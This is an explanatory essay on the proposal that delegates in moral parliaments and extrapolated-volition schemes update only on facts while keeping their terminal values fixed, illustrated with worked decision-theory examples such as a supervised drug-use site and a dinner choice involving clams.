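# Updating Delegates on Facts While Holding Their Values Fixed

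## Delegates, moral parliaments and the proposal to update only on facts

A delegate is an agent, imagined or built, that deliberates, bargains or votes on behalf of a person or of a moral view such as utilitarianism. The person a delegate represents is its principal. Philosophers, and more recently designers of decision software and theorists of artificial intelligence, have proposed settling disagreements by having delegates negotiate a decision in place of the parties. Any such scheme needs a rule for what delegates may learn as they negotiate. The facts-only rule allows them to revise their beliefs about the world, including their views on which means work, but not their basic values.

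Suppose Ruth supports the death penalty because she believes it deters murderers and so saves lives, while Daniel opposes it because he thinks it is wrong for a state to kill a prisoner, whatever the effects. If good evidence shows that executions deter nobody, Ruth's delegate, which cares about lives as she does, should vote against the death penalty. If the evidence shows that executions do deter murderers, her delegate should keep supporting it with more confidence. Daniel's delegate should vote no in either case, since his view never depended on deterrence. Neither delegate may change its values, even if Daniel's hears an excellent argument that saving lives matters more than keeping the state from killing prisoners.

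A *terminal value* is something a person values for its own sake, as most people value not being in pain. An *instrumental value* is something a person values because they believe it leads to something else they value, as most people value dentist's appointments only for keeping their teeth healthy. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, such as a commuter's 70 percent confidence that it will rain. A *factual crux* is a factual question whose answer would change someone's position. If a tenant wants the heating on all night only because he thinks reheating a cold flat costs more, his crux is whether it does. *Residual disagreement* is the disagreement that remains once the parties share the relevant factual beliefs. Two flatmates who both know what the heating costs may still disagree about using it because one likes a warm bedroom and the other a cold one.

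A facts-only update changes a delegate's credences and, through them, its instrumental values, but not its terminal values. The rival rule, full reflection, would also let moral argument and self-knowledge change its terminal values.

### The moral parliament

The best-known scheme with delegates is the moral parliament. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty* (2009), for a single person who does not know which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to the credence they give it. The delegates bargain with one another for support on various issues and then vote, and the person should do what the parliament decides. Bostrom described the model as a kind of metaphor, and he and his colleague Toby Ord did not think it was literally correct. A formal account came only in 2021, in Newberry and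 Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

The delegates bargain and vote as though a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. If they expected the option with the most votes to win, the delegates of a theory with 51 of 100 seats could win every vote and would have no reason to bargain. Suppose two blocs of 51 and 49 seats each rate their own favourite option at 1, the other bloc's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.8. Under majority voting, the larger bloc would get its favourite. Under the lottery, if each bloc votes for its favourite, the larger can expect only 0.51 and the smaller 0.49, so both gain by voting for the compromise. The parliament actually adopts whichever option gets the most votes, without the delegates knowing. Real delegates would soon find out, but Newberry and Ord point out that we can stipulate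 that imaginary ones don't.

The rule lets a small bloc win on the issues it cares about most. Bostrom imagined someone with 10 percent credence in total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of happiness, and 90 percent in egoism. The utilitarian delegates would use their bargaining power to get funding for research on threats to human survival, so that person might give part of his income to such research and otherwise live selfishly.

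Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 percent credence in a view on which only human welfare counts, 30 percent in one on which pigs count but the welfare of clams is negligible, 10 percent in one on which all animals count, and 20 percent in one that prohibits pork outright. If she followed her favourite theory, she would eat the pie, which she would enjoy most. If she chose the option most likely to be permissible, she would eat the linguine, which two views with a combined credence of 50 percent allow. They think the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry. Few delegates would put it first, but none strongly objects to it, whereas 60 of the 100 object to the pie and 10 to the linguine.

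One of Kira's moral disagreements may actually be factual. The delegates who dismiss clams and those who defend them could share every value and differ only on whether clams can suffer. If so, a good enough science of molluscs would merge the two groups. The linguine would be permissible to 60 delegates if clams feel nothing, but only to the 20 whose sole concern is pork if clams do suffer. Newberry and Ord don't need to address this because, like other writers on moral uncertainty, they take the decision's options and credences as given.

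For a single person, that simplification does little harm. The delegates all share that person's factual beliefs, and the model can still represent moral learning. If Kira comes to find the prohibition on pork less convincing, its delegates keep their view but lose seats. Participants in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online attempt to formalise the model, mostly assumed that each delegate has a constant utility function, a fixed numerical scale of how good each outcome is by the delegate's values. One participant suggested that delegates might trade small changes in these scales instead of votes, though every delegate would return to its original scale after the vote. Another wanted as little persuasion between delegates as possible, to keep the mathematics clean.

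### Delegates for different people

Writers can easily slide from a parliament of theories to a parliament of people. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) first describes the parliament that might steer an AI as a simulated group of stakeholders, and a few lines later as a set of moral theories, with seats allocated by how likely each is to be true. In *Navigating donation dilemmas* (2025), the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck explicitly allows both readings for one piece of software, whose delegates may stand for different individuals or for different perspectives within one uncertain donor.

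The difference matters for learning. Ruth and Daniel have different factual beliefs, so somebody has to decide whether Ruth's delegate votes on the facts as Ruth sees them or on the facts as they are. And if each person has one seat, moral learning cannot change how seats are allocated, so it can only happen through a change in the delegate's own moral views.

A designer also cannot ignore differences in belief and just add up what everyone wants. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a mathematical paper on an agent that acts for several principals, proves that the standard method, maximising a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions, is not generally Pareto-optimal when the principals hold different beliefs. Some principals may expect another policy to be better, while none expects it to be worse. A parliament of people therefore needs a rule about beliefs, whether it corrects them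 or lets each delegate bargain using its own beliefs.

### Extrapolated volition

In AI theory, a person's extrapolated volition is what she would want if she knew more, had considered more arguments and understood herself better. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) introduced the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfil his request without helping him, since he would have asked for box B had he known one simple fact. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should start from the extrapolated volitions of all humanity, to the extent that these cohere.

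Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki page from 2016, describes three directions of extrapolation. The first is knowledge. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring lemonade because he would want it if he knew what was there. The second is considering more arguments. Someone bent on revenge against the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about how revenge affects civilisations. The third is self-knowledge, with some added self-control. A man who believes he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart might drop the campaign if he saw a printout of his emotions that showed a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes.

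The facts-only proposal keeps the growth in knowledge and drops, or at least limits, the other two. The examples suggest that knowledge is harder to separate from the other two than it sounds. The effect of revenge on civilisations is largely a question of fact, so a delegate could learn it even under the strictest facts-only rule. If its principal wanted revenge only as a means to a lasting peace, the delegate should then give up the revenge. The bitterness of the man with the green shoes is also a fact, but here the rule needs more exact wording. The delegate may learn that its principal is bitter, but may not treat this as a reason to want different things for their own sake.

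Yudkowsky also used the term "distance" for how far an extrapolation goes. At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the matter, as Fred would about the diamond. At medium distance, the person would agree only after extended education and argument. At long distance, the present person would find the result incomprehensible. The facts-only rule stays within short distance in the diamond case, but learning facts can also take a delegate much further. Fred is a hunter-gatherer in the essay and has never heard of artificial intelligence. Teaching him enough to have an opinion on how to program one would take years, and he would reject many of his people's beliefs on the way.

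Yudkowsky thought a human acting for a friend should stop where the friend would stop agreeing, because people extrapolate badly and are too eager to run other people's lives for their own good. He wanted an AI to go further, including by allowing for moral growth, so that the present generation's errors would not bind all later ones.

Bostrom's parliament became part of CEV as a way to deal with people whose extrapolated volitions still conflict. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, traces how this happened and finds a flaw in the resulting plan, in which delegates for billions of people negotiate and vote. The flaw appears if a few fanatics want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. All delegates act as though a lottery will decide, so even a handful of votes for the worst punishment looks like a real risk, and the majority's delegates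 will agree to a lesser but still horrible punishment to remove it. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on the Arbital page. Updating only on facts would not fix the flaw, because Cederborg stipulates that the fanatics hold a sincere normative position, such as that heretics deserve to suffer, and a delegate who may learn only facts will keep it.

### Where the facts-only rule comes from

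The facts-only rule for delegates has no founding text, and its parts come from several sources, the oldest of them in moral philosophy. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay by the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author, collects a line of definitions of what is good for a person. Henry Sidgwick considered in 1874 that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him, which is very nearly a facts-only standard. Later definitions require more. John Harsanyi's 1982 version requires all the relevant factual information, the greatest possible care in reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Peter Railton's 1986 version requires the person to be fully and vividly informed about himself too.

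These philosophers were not designing a negotiation, but Nick Tarleton was in a 2010 proposal that crazy88 and the co-author quote in their essay. He proposed correcting each person's preferences by "factual correction and reflection", and only then having the extrapolated people negotiate a combined utility function. Without the reflection, the delegates would be updated only on facts. A comment beneath the essay suggests taking a model of how someone decides, separating the terminal values from the empirical beliefs, putting in better beliefs and running the model again. A man who reaches for a glass of bleach because he believes it is water would then get water.

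In a recent bioethics paper, *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues give the most explicit version of this proposal for a parliament of different people. They describe software that simulates people with different moral outlooks dividing a health budget. They object to earlier systems that ask participants to choose between concrete cases, such as two candidates for a kidney, and fit an algorithm to the answers. Judgments about concrete cases mix moral values with empirical beliefs, so the algorithm may reproduce mistakes that the participants would reject if they knew more.

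The tool therefore takes ends from participants and means from experts. Participants state their ends as numerical weights on such matters as the priority of children over the elderly. Experts supply each project's scale, which is how much good it would do according to someone who valued all of its effects, and the share of the benefit that each group receives. Suppose a vaccination programme has a scale of 100 and sends 80 percent of its benefits to children and 20 percent to the elderly. A participant who gives children full weight and the elderly half weight scores it at 100 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 90. If new evidence halves the scale, the score falls to 45, but the participant's weights do not change.

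This is a division of labour more than an update, because the experts' judgments are used from the start and the delegates have no factual beliefs to correct. The published case studies also make little use of the factual half of the scheme. The six participants are invented, and Clatterbuck and colleagues assigned every project the same scale to concentrate on moral differences, an assumption they call unrealistic. Clatterbuck acknowledges elsewhere that many real disagreements stem from empirical matters, some of which the tool can represent, but the judgment of how well a project serves a given value still comes from outside. This is convenient for a donor who trusts the experts, but a principal who distrusts them might wonder in what sense the delegate still represents her.

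Applying the rule requires separating a person's beliefs cleanly enough from their values. This seems easy in Ruth's case but is harder for Bob, a character in the essay *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. In one version of his story, Bob opposes abortion because he thinks that God's commands determine what is right and that the Bible contains a command against abortion. Anyone can look up what the Bible contains, but it is much less clear that an expert could settle for Bob whether God's commands determine what is right, or whether his conviction that they do is a belief or a value.

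Even if facts and values can be cleanly separated, one may still ask whether a delegate's values should stay fixed when its principal would have been glad to change them. It is also an open question how much delegates would disagree once they shared the facts. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating moral preferences*, asks whether even idealised moral advisers could rank the same alternatives differently. Delegates who share the facts will have little left to bargain about if most moral conflict is like Ruth's side of the quarrel over the death penalty, but they will still need the parliament if most of it is like Daniel's.

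## How a facts-only update works

A delegate under the facts-only rule needs a set of credences and a utility function. It combines them in the way that is standard in decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Call each way the world might be, for all the delegate knows, a *state*. To score an action, the delegate goes through the states one at a time and multiplies its credence in each by the utility of what the action would lead to there. The sum of these products is the action's expected utility:

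EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

Here a is the action, s is a state, p(s) is the delegate's credence in that state, and u(a, s) is how good the action's outcome would be in that state by the delegate's values. The sign Σ means adding up the products over all states. The delegate favours the action with the highest score.

A facts-only update replaces p with a better-informed set of credences and leaves u unchanged. The delegate then recalculates every score. The rule needs no separate clause for instrumental values, because a delegate's preference for one means over another is just a result of the sum and changes when the sum does.

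*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* describes a bet with equal chances of gaining 100 units of utility and losing 80. Its expected utility is 100 × ½ − 80 × ½ = 10, which is greater than the 0 from declining. If the bettor then learns that her chance of winning is only 40 percent, its expected utility falls to 100 × 0.4 − 80 × 0.6 = −8. She should now decline it, although she likes winning and dislikes losing exactly as much as before.

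The idea is much older than the formula. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume held that a desire can be unreasonable in only two ways. It can rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or it can lead a person to choose means that will not achieve the end. Someone who wants a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent stops wanting it once he is sure that it doesn't. He also becomes indifferent to an action he wanted only as a means once he sees that it won't work. Without such a mistake, Hume thought, no desire is contrary to reason, even a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger. A designer who thinks that some values are mistaken can still adopt the rule, because she may hold that correcting them isn't a delegate's job.

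The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside whether a person's beliefs are reasonable and whether her desires are appropriate. The facts-only rule is stricter because it adds a standard for beliefs, though it adds none for desires.

The rule also excludes some familiar kinds of moral reasoning. In reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, a person adjusts her principles and her other beliefs until they fit together. Cordes (2024), in *The playing field of empirical facts*, argues that new empirical beliefs can upset this fit and give her reason to change her principles, and that moral convictions can sometimes help her choose between competing descriptions of the facts. A facts-only delegate never changes its utility function in response to new credences, and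 it may not favor a description or doubt a finding on moral grounds.

### A supervised drug-use site

Suppose a city is deciding whether to open a site where people can take drugs while staff stand by to treat overdoses. Two delegates score the proposal as the number of lives it would save in a year minus the units of disorder it would cause in the neighbourhood. Not opening the site scores 0.

Delegate A expects the site to save 10 lives and cause 2 units of disorder, so it scores the site at 10 − 2 = +8 and supports it. Delegate B expects 1 life saved and 6 units of disorder, so it scores the site at 1 − 6 = −5 and opposes it. Their utility functions are identical, even though their disagreement looks moral. Both then accept evidence that the site would save 6 lives and cause 3 units of disorder. Each now scores the site at 6 − 3 = +3, so Delegate A supports it less strongly than before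 and Delegate B now supports it too.

Delegate C accepts the same evidence but weighs disorder three times as heavily. Its score is 6 − 3 × 3 = −3, so it opposes the site. More generally, a delegate that gives disorder a weight of w scores the site at 6 − 3w, and opposes it if w is more than 2. Delegate C's position still depends on the facts. If Delegate A's original estimates had been right, Delegate C would have scored the site at 10 − 3 × 2 = +4 and supported it. So whether A and C still disagree once they share the facts depends on what the facts are.

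Medicine has real cases of this kind. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, John Harsanyi discusses patients with a painful terminal illness who risk becoming addicted to their painkillers, and presumes that most would want to keep taking them. Sigmund Freud refused any strong painkiller during his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly. Freud and the other patients could agree on everything the drug does to the body and still choose differently.

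Delegate D thinks assisting drug use is wrong in itself, so the evidence about lives and disorder does not change its vote. It would vote for the proposal only if it learned that the plan does not involve assisting drug use, for example because the building will be an ordinary clinic.

Delegate D is hard to express as a utility function. A designer might subtract a fixed penalty of 100 whenever the city assists drug use, which would give the site a score of 6 − 3 − 100 = −97. But then Delegate D would support a site that saved 104 lives with the same disorder, while its principal might reject the site no matter how many lives it saved. Rethink Priorities, the research group behind the software in which simulated delegates divided a health budget, acknowledges a similar difficulty with deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm. Deontologists may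 care more about what is permissible than about how much value an act produces, so numerical weights may not suit them. The facts-only rule does not need numbers. If Delegate D has a flat prohibition instead of a utility function, the update leaves the prohibition alone and changes only the delegate's beliefs about which acts fall under it.

### Kira's dinner, with better information about clams

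The drug-site example makes clear from the start which parts of each delegate are beliefs and which are values. Philosophers' descriptions of moral theories are often less clear about this, and Newberry and Ord's dinner example shows how much the distinction can matter.

Kira has 100 delegates. The 40 for Human Welfare accept only the pork pie, and the 30 for Vertebrate Welfare (pigs count, clams don't) accept only the linguine with clams. The 10 for Animal Welfare accept only the lentil curry, and the 20 for No Pork accept either the linguine or the curry. The linguine therefore starts with 50 delegates, the pie with 40 and the curry with 30.

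Newberry and Ord do not say whether the Vertebrate Welfare delegates dismiss clams because they think clams cannot feel. If so, and they learn that clams suffer about as much as the Animal Welfare delegates already believed, all 30 must switch from linguine to curry. Linguine then falls from 50 to 20, the curry rises from 30 to 60, and the pie stays at 40. But the delegates might think that the suffering of such a simple creature does not matter. In that case, no fact about clams would make them switch, and the counts would not change.

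The same question applies to the 40 Human Welfare delegates. Few people today doubt that pigs can feel, but a delegate could in principle dismiss all animals because of a belief that they can't. If these 40 also held their view on factual grounds and corrected their mistake, every delegate in the parliament would find the curry permissible.

| Dish | No delegate changes its mind | Vertebrate Welfare delegates learn that clams feel | Human Welfare delegates also learn that animals feel |
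|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Linguine with clams | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Lentil curry | 30 | 60 | 100 |

The same evidence can thus leave the disagreement unchanged or remove it entirely, depending on how someone classifies two short descriptions of moral views.

The update matters more for some decision methods than for others. If Kira picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she switches from linguine to curry once the Vertebrate Welfare delegates learn about clams. If she follows her favourite theory, she no longer has a clear favourite, because the Vertebrate Welfare and Animal Welfare delegates now agree about everything on the menu. If she treats them as one theory, it has 40 percent of her credence, the same as Human Welfare. The bargaining parliament probably chooses curry with or without the update, but the number of delegates who think curry is the only acceptable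 dish rises from 10 to 40.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives a clearer example. Abdullah, a grant-maker, has an application for migraine research that would involve injecting rats with a huge number of randomly chosen chemicals. He gives some credence to a form of utilitarianism on which all sentient creatures have moral status, and the people involved believe that rats are sentient. On this view, the research scores −50, where the best application scores 20. Because that score depends on a factual belief, proof that rats feel nothing would remove the objection. Abdullah's other view gives moral status only to humans, so no discovery about rats would affect it.

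A designer therefore cannot apply the rule to a moral view until someone has stated which of its claims are factual. Finding this out for a real person is a separate and harder task, because she may never have asked herself why she ignores clams.

### Private priors and common credences

The rule requires a delegate to adopt better-informed credences. Delegates can get these in two ways. In a private-priors scheme, each delegate starts with its principal's beliefs and revises them in response to evidence that all the delegates see. In a common-credences scheme, all the delegates replace their principals' beliefs with a single shared set.

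A *prior* is a credence that someone holds before seeing a piece of evidence. A delegate conditions on the evidence by multiplying its prior in each hypothesis by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so they add up to 1. Two delegates who do this correctly with the same evidence can still end up with different beliefs if they started with different priors.

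The drug-site delegates both reached +3 because they fully adopted the figures of 6 lives and 3 units of disorder. With private priors, they might treat these figures as one study to weigh against what they already believed. If each gives the study the same weight as its prior, its new estimates lie halfway between the two. Delegate A then expects 8 lives and 2.5 units of disorder, for a score of +5.5. Delegate B expects 3.5 lives and 4.5 units of disorder, for a score of −1. The delegates are closer together, but neither changes its vote. Delegate B's score rises above 0 only if it gives the study more than 5/3 times the weight of its prior.

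More studies would usually close the gap, but in two cases they might not. First, if a delegate gives a hypothesis zero credence, no evidence can raise it, since zero multiplied by anything is zero. Second, delegates may disagree about how strong the evidence is. Delegate B's principal may suspect that the researchers favour such sites and would have reported good results whatever happened. On that view, the report is just as likely if the site fails as if it works, so it gives Delegate B no reason to change its estimate. Delegate A, whose principal trusts the researchers, should change its estimate a lot after reading the same report.

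Private priors let the principal recognise the delegate as hers, because it has her beliefs, corrected by evidence as she would correct them if she reasoned well. But they can also preserve the mistakes that the rule should remove. Harsanyi describes a man called Ron who has pneumonia and wants a particular drug because he believes it is the best one, though it would do nothing for him. Harsanyi argues that Ron's informed preference is for the drug that works, because he would want it if he knew the medical facts. A delegate with Ron's prior might come to want the effective drug after reading the medical trials, but if Ron were stubborn enough, it would keep asking for the useless one. Harsanyi's standard points towards common credences, at least where the facts are as well established as they are in Ron's case.

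Writers on moral uncertainty mostly assume, without discussion, that the same credences apply to every moral theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model gives each theory its own utility function but uses a single set of probabilities about the world for all of them. This is natural if the theories all belong to one person.

Giving all the delegates the same credences could change Kira's vote before anyone does new research on clams. If the Vertebrate Welfare and Animal Welfare delegates differ only on whether clams can feel, their 30-to-10 split of seats reflects only Kira's 75 percent confidence that clams feel nothing. She should combine the two groups into one bloc of 40 delegates who all think there is a one-in-four chance that clams suffer. That bloc should reject the linguine if the clams, supposing they can feel, would lose more than four times what Kira would gain by having linguine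 instead of curry. This is quite plausible, since the clams would lose their lives and Kira would gain a slightly nicer dinner. The counts would then be 20 for linguine, 40 for the pie and 60 for the curry.

When different people are involved, someone has to supply the common credences. These must cover every factual question that matters to any delegate, including questions the others consider irrelevant. For the drug site, estimates of lives and disorder are enough for Delegates A, B and C, but Delegate D also needs to know what the staff would do.

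The supplier also has a lot of power. Rethink Priorities' original moral parliament software, which compares charitable projects, gives every delegate the same credences. Its designers recognise that a person's worldview can include factual beliefs, such as expectations about the long-term future, but they store these beliefs with the projects. One project, the Cassandra Fund, would raise public awareness of threats to human survival. When the designers multiplied their estimate of how much good it would do by ten, many more of the simulated worldviews strongly favoured it. Person-affecting consequentialism did not, because the designers' version counts only people who are already alive and so gives no weight to a bigger estimate of the value of future generations. The designers could also make a project that promotes the arts rank first for almost every worldview by raising the same kind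 of estimate.

They also report choosing their default estimates partly so that each worldview would rank the projects intuitively. That is reasonable in software meant mainly for teaching, and users can change the numbers. In a real negotiation it would be a serious fault, because the supplier would be adjusting the facts to produce the votes he expected. Even a supplier who avoids this may have to make value judgments in the factual findings, such as what counts as disorder.

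People who do not trust one another's facts may still agree on a procedure for finding them. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of two honest scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, who want to program an AI with the mass of the electron. Millikan thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and Nannikan thinks it is a million times smaller. Neither would accept the other's figure or a compromise halfway between the exponents. They might, however, agree to give the AI the rules of probability and a prior that favours simple hypotheses, and let it work out the answer. Arbital points out that this is easier to agree on before the AI has produced an answer. The principals of Delegates A and B could likewise choose a panel of researchers and a method for the study before there are any results. If B's principal suspects bias, it should object then. The agreement may not hold once the results are out, since a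 principal who dislikes them can always decide that the method was wrong.

### Reasoning errors and unsettled facts

A person can know all the relevant facts and still draw the wrong conclusion about what to do. Harsanyi allows for this by defining informed preferences as those a person would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a simpler way with another week's thought. In terms of the formula, such a person's p and u may both be fine, and only the scoring is wrong. A facts-only delegate should do the scoring correctly, which doesn't change its principal's values even if it reverses a plan the principal has had for years.

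But it can be difficult to tell an error from a value. Suppose Delegate B's principal accepts that the site would save 6 lives and cause 3 units of disorder, but still opposes it. He may not have thought it through. Or he may weigh disorder more than twice as heavily as anyone realised, or share Delegate D's objection to assisting drug use without having mentioned it. A designer who always assumed the first explanation would overrule people's values and describe this as helping them reason.

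Some conflicts involve neither kind of mistake. Harsanyi considers a man addicted to a drug who has decided, after careful thought, that he would be better off without it, but who still takes it whenever the urge comes. Harsanyi counts the considered decision as the man's real preference if he seems serious about it, for example because he seeks medical help. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the facts-only rule, because the man already knows what the drug does to him. Someone has to decide which of his two desires goes into the utility function before applying the rule.

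Delegates face many questions that no one can yet answer. The rule can still apply to these because it works with credences and doesn't require certainty. Since nobody can really predict the future, Harsanyi suggests listing the likely scenarios and carefully assigning each a probability based on the best information available. A facts-only update can therefore correct a false belief, but often it replaces a poorly supported probability with a better supported one, which may itself change later.

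The estimate of 6 lives might be an average. Researchers might think the site is equally likely to save 11 lives or 1, with 3 units of disorder either way. Delegates A and B would score it at +8 in the good case and −2 in the bad one. The average is still +3, so they would support the site. A more cautious delegate with the same view of lives and disorder might judge every action by its worst possible outcome, a rule known as maximin. That delegate would vote against the site because its worst outcome scores −2.

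Maximin delegates do not fit the formula for expected utility, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to leave such theories out of their model. A designer can still update a maximin delegate on facts by keeping its attitude to risk fixed along with its values. The supplier of common credences must then report the whole range of possible outcomes as well as the average. Rethink Priorities does something similar, treating attitudes to risk as part of a worldview. A designer who thought the only rational policy was to maximise expected utility might object that maximin is a reasoning error and should be corrected. The facts-only rule does not settle whether maximin should be kept fixed or corrected.

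Uncertainty can also give delegates a reason to find out more before they decide. For example, a short trial with negligible effects of its own might reveal whether the site saves 11 lives or 1. If the city opened the site only after a good result, Delegates A and B would expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = +4 from the trial, compared with +3 from opening the site immediately. Delegate C, which gives disorder more weight, scores the site at 11 − 9 = +2 in the good case and 1 − 9 = −8 in the bad one. It opposes opening the site now, but expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = +1 from the trial and should vote for it. The maximin delegate has no objection, since the worst result of the trial is that the city does not open the site. Delegate D still votes no, because a trial would also assist drug use.

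## Terminal and instrumental values

The facts-only rule presupposes that a person's values divide into ends and means. The usual test is to ask, for each thing she wants, whether she would still want it if it led to nothing else.

Money is a clear example of something people value instrumentally. Greenberg (2018), in *Intrinsic Values*, a talk on how people can discover what they value, imagines hyperinflation so severe that money buys nothing. Most people would then see it as mere paper, so they must have valued it for its effects. But someone who has just had a wonderful experience would be puzzled if a friend asked what he got out of it, which suggests that he values the experience for itself.

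The test only works if the person sets aside every consequence, and it is easy to miss one. In Greenberg's example, someone wonders whether he values a huge pile of gold coins for its own sake. He remembers to rule out buying a pirate ship and making himself king, but assumes without noticing that he could turn the gold into a statue of himself. Because he values the statue, he wrongly concludes that he values the gold for its own sake.

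Coren (2023), in *Testing for intrinsic value, for us as we are*, argues that ordinary people can hardly ever complete the test, because stripping away a thing's good consequences makes it harder to judge whether what remains is good. For example, it is difficult even to imagine a brisk daily walk without the fitness, stress relief and pleasure well enough to evaluate it. Coren concludes that we cannot verify whether particular things are intrinsically good. A designer only needs to find out what a principal values, but she has to ask the principal to perform the same exercise.

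### Free speech, chastity and independence

Some people defend free speech because it leads to truth, promotes autonomy or supports democracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* points out that each of these defences fails for speech that does not serve its goal. The entry also describes a different view, on which free speech limits what a state may do to its citizens regardless of the effects. Evidence about effects should matter a great deal to people who defend free speech for its results and very little to people who hold this other view.

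It is harder to tell which group someone belongs to. Love of All Wisdom's blog post *Why freedom of speech matters* (2026) suggests that anyone who supported free speech because it makes true ideas popular would understandably favour censorship by now. The blogger still supports free speech, but for another reason. People can never be certain they have found the truth, so they need others to be free to prove them wrong. If an interviewer asked him, "Would you still want free speech if it didn't make true ideas popular?", he would say yes, and she might wrongly record a terminal value. To avoid this mistake, she would have to rule out all of his reasons at once, including any he had not thought of yet.

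A person who values chastity may have no reasons for it to rule out. Hume thought that societies expect chastity of women because men want to be sure which children are theirs. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* explains that this reason covers only women of child-bearing age, but that education and the force of general rules extend the norm to all women. Suppose a man who grew up with the norm thinks a widow of seventy should observe it. By the standard test, chastity is a terminal value for him. By Hume's account, he is applying a rule where it no longer has a purpose. A delegate that relied on the test would keep the norm even if paternity tests became cheap and reliable. One that relied on Hume's account would drop it for the widow immediately, and perhaps for everyone else once such tests existed. Asking the man may not help, since people often stick to a moral judgment after running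 out of reasons for it.

National independence is a rare issue on which pollsters have tried something like the test with a large sample. In 2011 the Scottish Social Attitudes Survey asked 1,197 adults (a figure from HuffPost UK) about independence under two assumptions. What Scotland Thinks reports that 65 percent were in favour if people would be £500 a year better off (*Would you be in favour or against independence if people were £500 better off*), and 21 percent were if people would be £500 a year worse off. At least 44 percent of the sample supported independence in the first case but not in the second.

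The answers show how much people want independence compared with money, but not why they want it, so we can't conclude that independence is a terminal value for the 21 percent and an instrumental one for the 44 percent. Someone in the 21 percent, who would accept the loss, might want independence only because they expect it to bring fairer laws. Others might refuse the loss even though they value independence for its own sake, because it is worth only £300 a year to them.

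By 2013 support had fallen to 52 percent with the gain and 16 percent with the loss, although the questions specified the same sums. People may have changed their minds about other consequences of independence or come to value it less, and the survey doesn't show which.

People also answer differently after more thought. After reading some philosophy, Greenberg believed that all his values beyond himself and his community came down to the happiness and suffering of conscious beings. He later decided that he had misunderstood his own mind and also cared about people believing true things and about not doing great harm in the course of helping. He thinks a person's intrinsic values are an empirical fact about her brain, and that she can be wrong about them. If so, a delegate built from his earlier answers would have had the wrong utility function from the start, and correcting it would not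 violate the rule. But someone whose values had really changed might describe the experience the same way.

Greenberg also surveyed people in the United States about 60 possible intrinsic values, and 57 percent said one of theirs was humans having the freedom to pursue what they choose. He warns that such results should be treated with great caution, even though he tried to exclude respondents who had not understood what an intrinsic value is.

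### Dewey on revising ends and means together

All this assumes that a person has settled ends, even if they are hard to find. The American philosopher John Dewey denied this in "Theory of Valuation" (1939). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates his view with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log that could bridge it is narrow at one end, she has bad balance, and a fall would injure her seriously. A hungry-looking bear is on the other side. She decides she doesn't much want to get to the lake after all. Dewey thought it irrational to treat an end as fixed before finding out what reaching it would involve and lead to.

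The ditch example is not a serious problem for the facts-only rule, because a defender can say that reaching the lake was never a terminal value. The woman wanted a pleasant afternoon and no broken bones, and the log and the bear changed her estimate of which plan would give her both. Dewey accepted that deliberation has to stop at what he called "the brute act of holding something dear". He added only that a person may later reconsider what she holds dear.

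The encyclopedia's other example is harder to explain away. A man who normally wants cheap, durable suits and doesn't care much about style needs one for job interviews. Some of his reasoning is about means, since a stylish suit may help him get the job. But he also expects to care more about style once he is earning more, so he has to decide whether to buy for his current tastes or his future ones. Dewey held that the man's old priorities cannot settle this. He learns how much weight to give each quality by seeing them combined in an actual suit, and he may leave the shop caring more about style.

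If values generally work like this, the timing of a designer's questions about them matters. In the health-budget software described earlier, participants state in the abstract how much priority the elderly should have. A participant might choose half weight, then see that this would close a particular hospice and want to raise the weight. She may have learned what her number meant, or she may have changed her values. The rule allows only the first kind of revision, and she may be unable to say which kind hers was. The designer could ask about hospices from the start, but the software's creators avoided concrete cases because people's answers to them mix values with factual beliefs.

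### Means that become ends

A means can also become an end through long habit. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argues that activities people take up for another purpose often become motives in their own right. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living still longs for it after becoming a wealthy banker. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up devoting his life to the subject. A mother who never wanted her child looks after him at first only because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes he will support her in old age. She comes to love him and stands by him even when he has become a criminal who lives off her and the neighbours blame her for indulging him.

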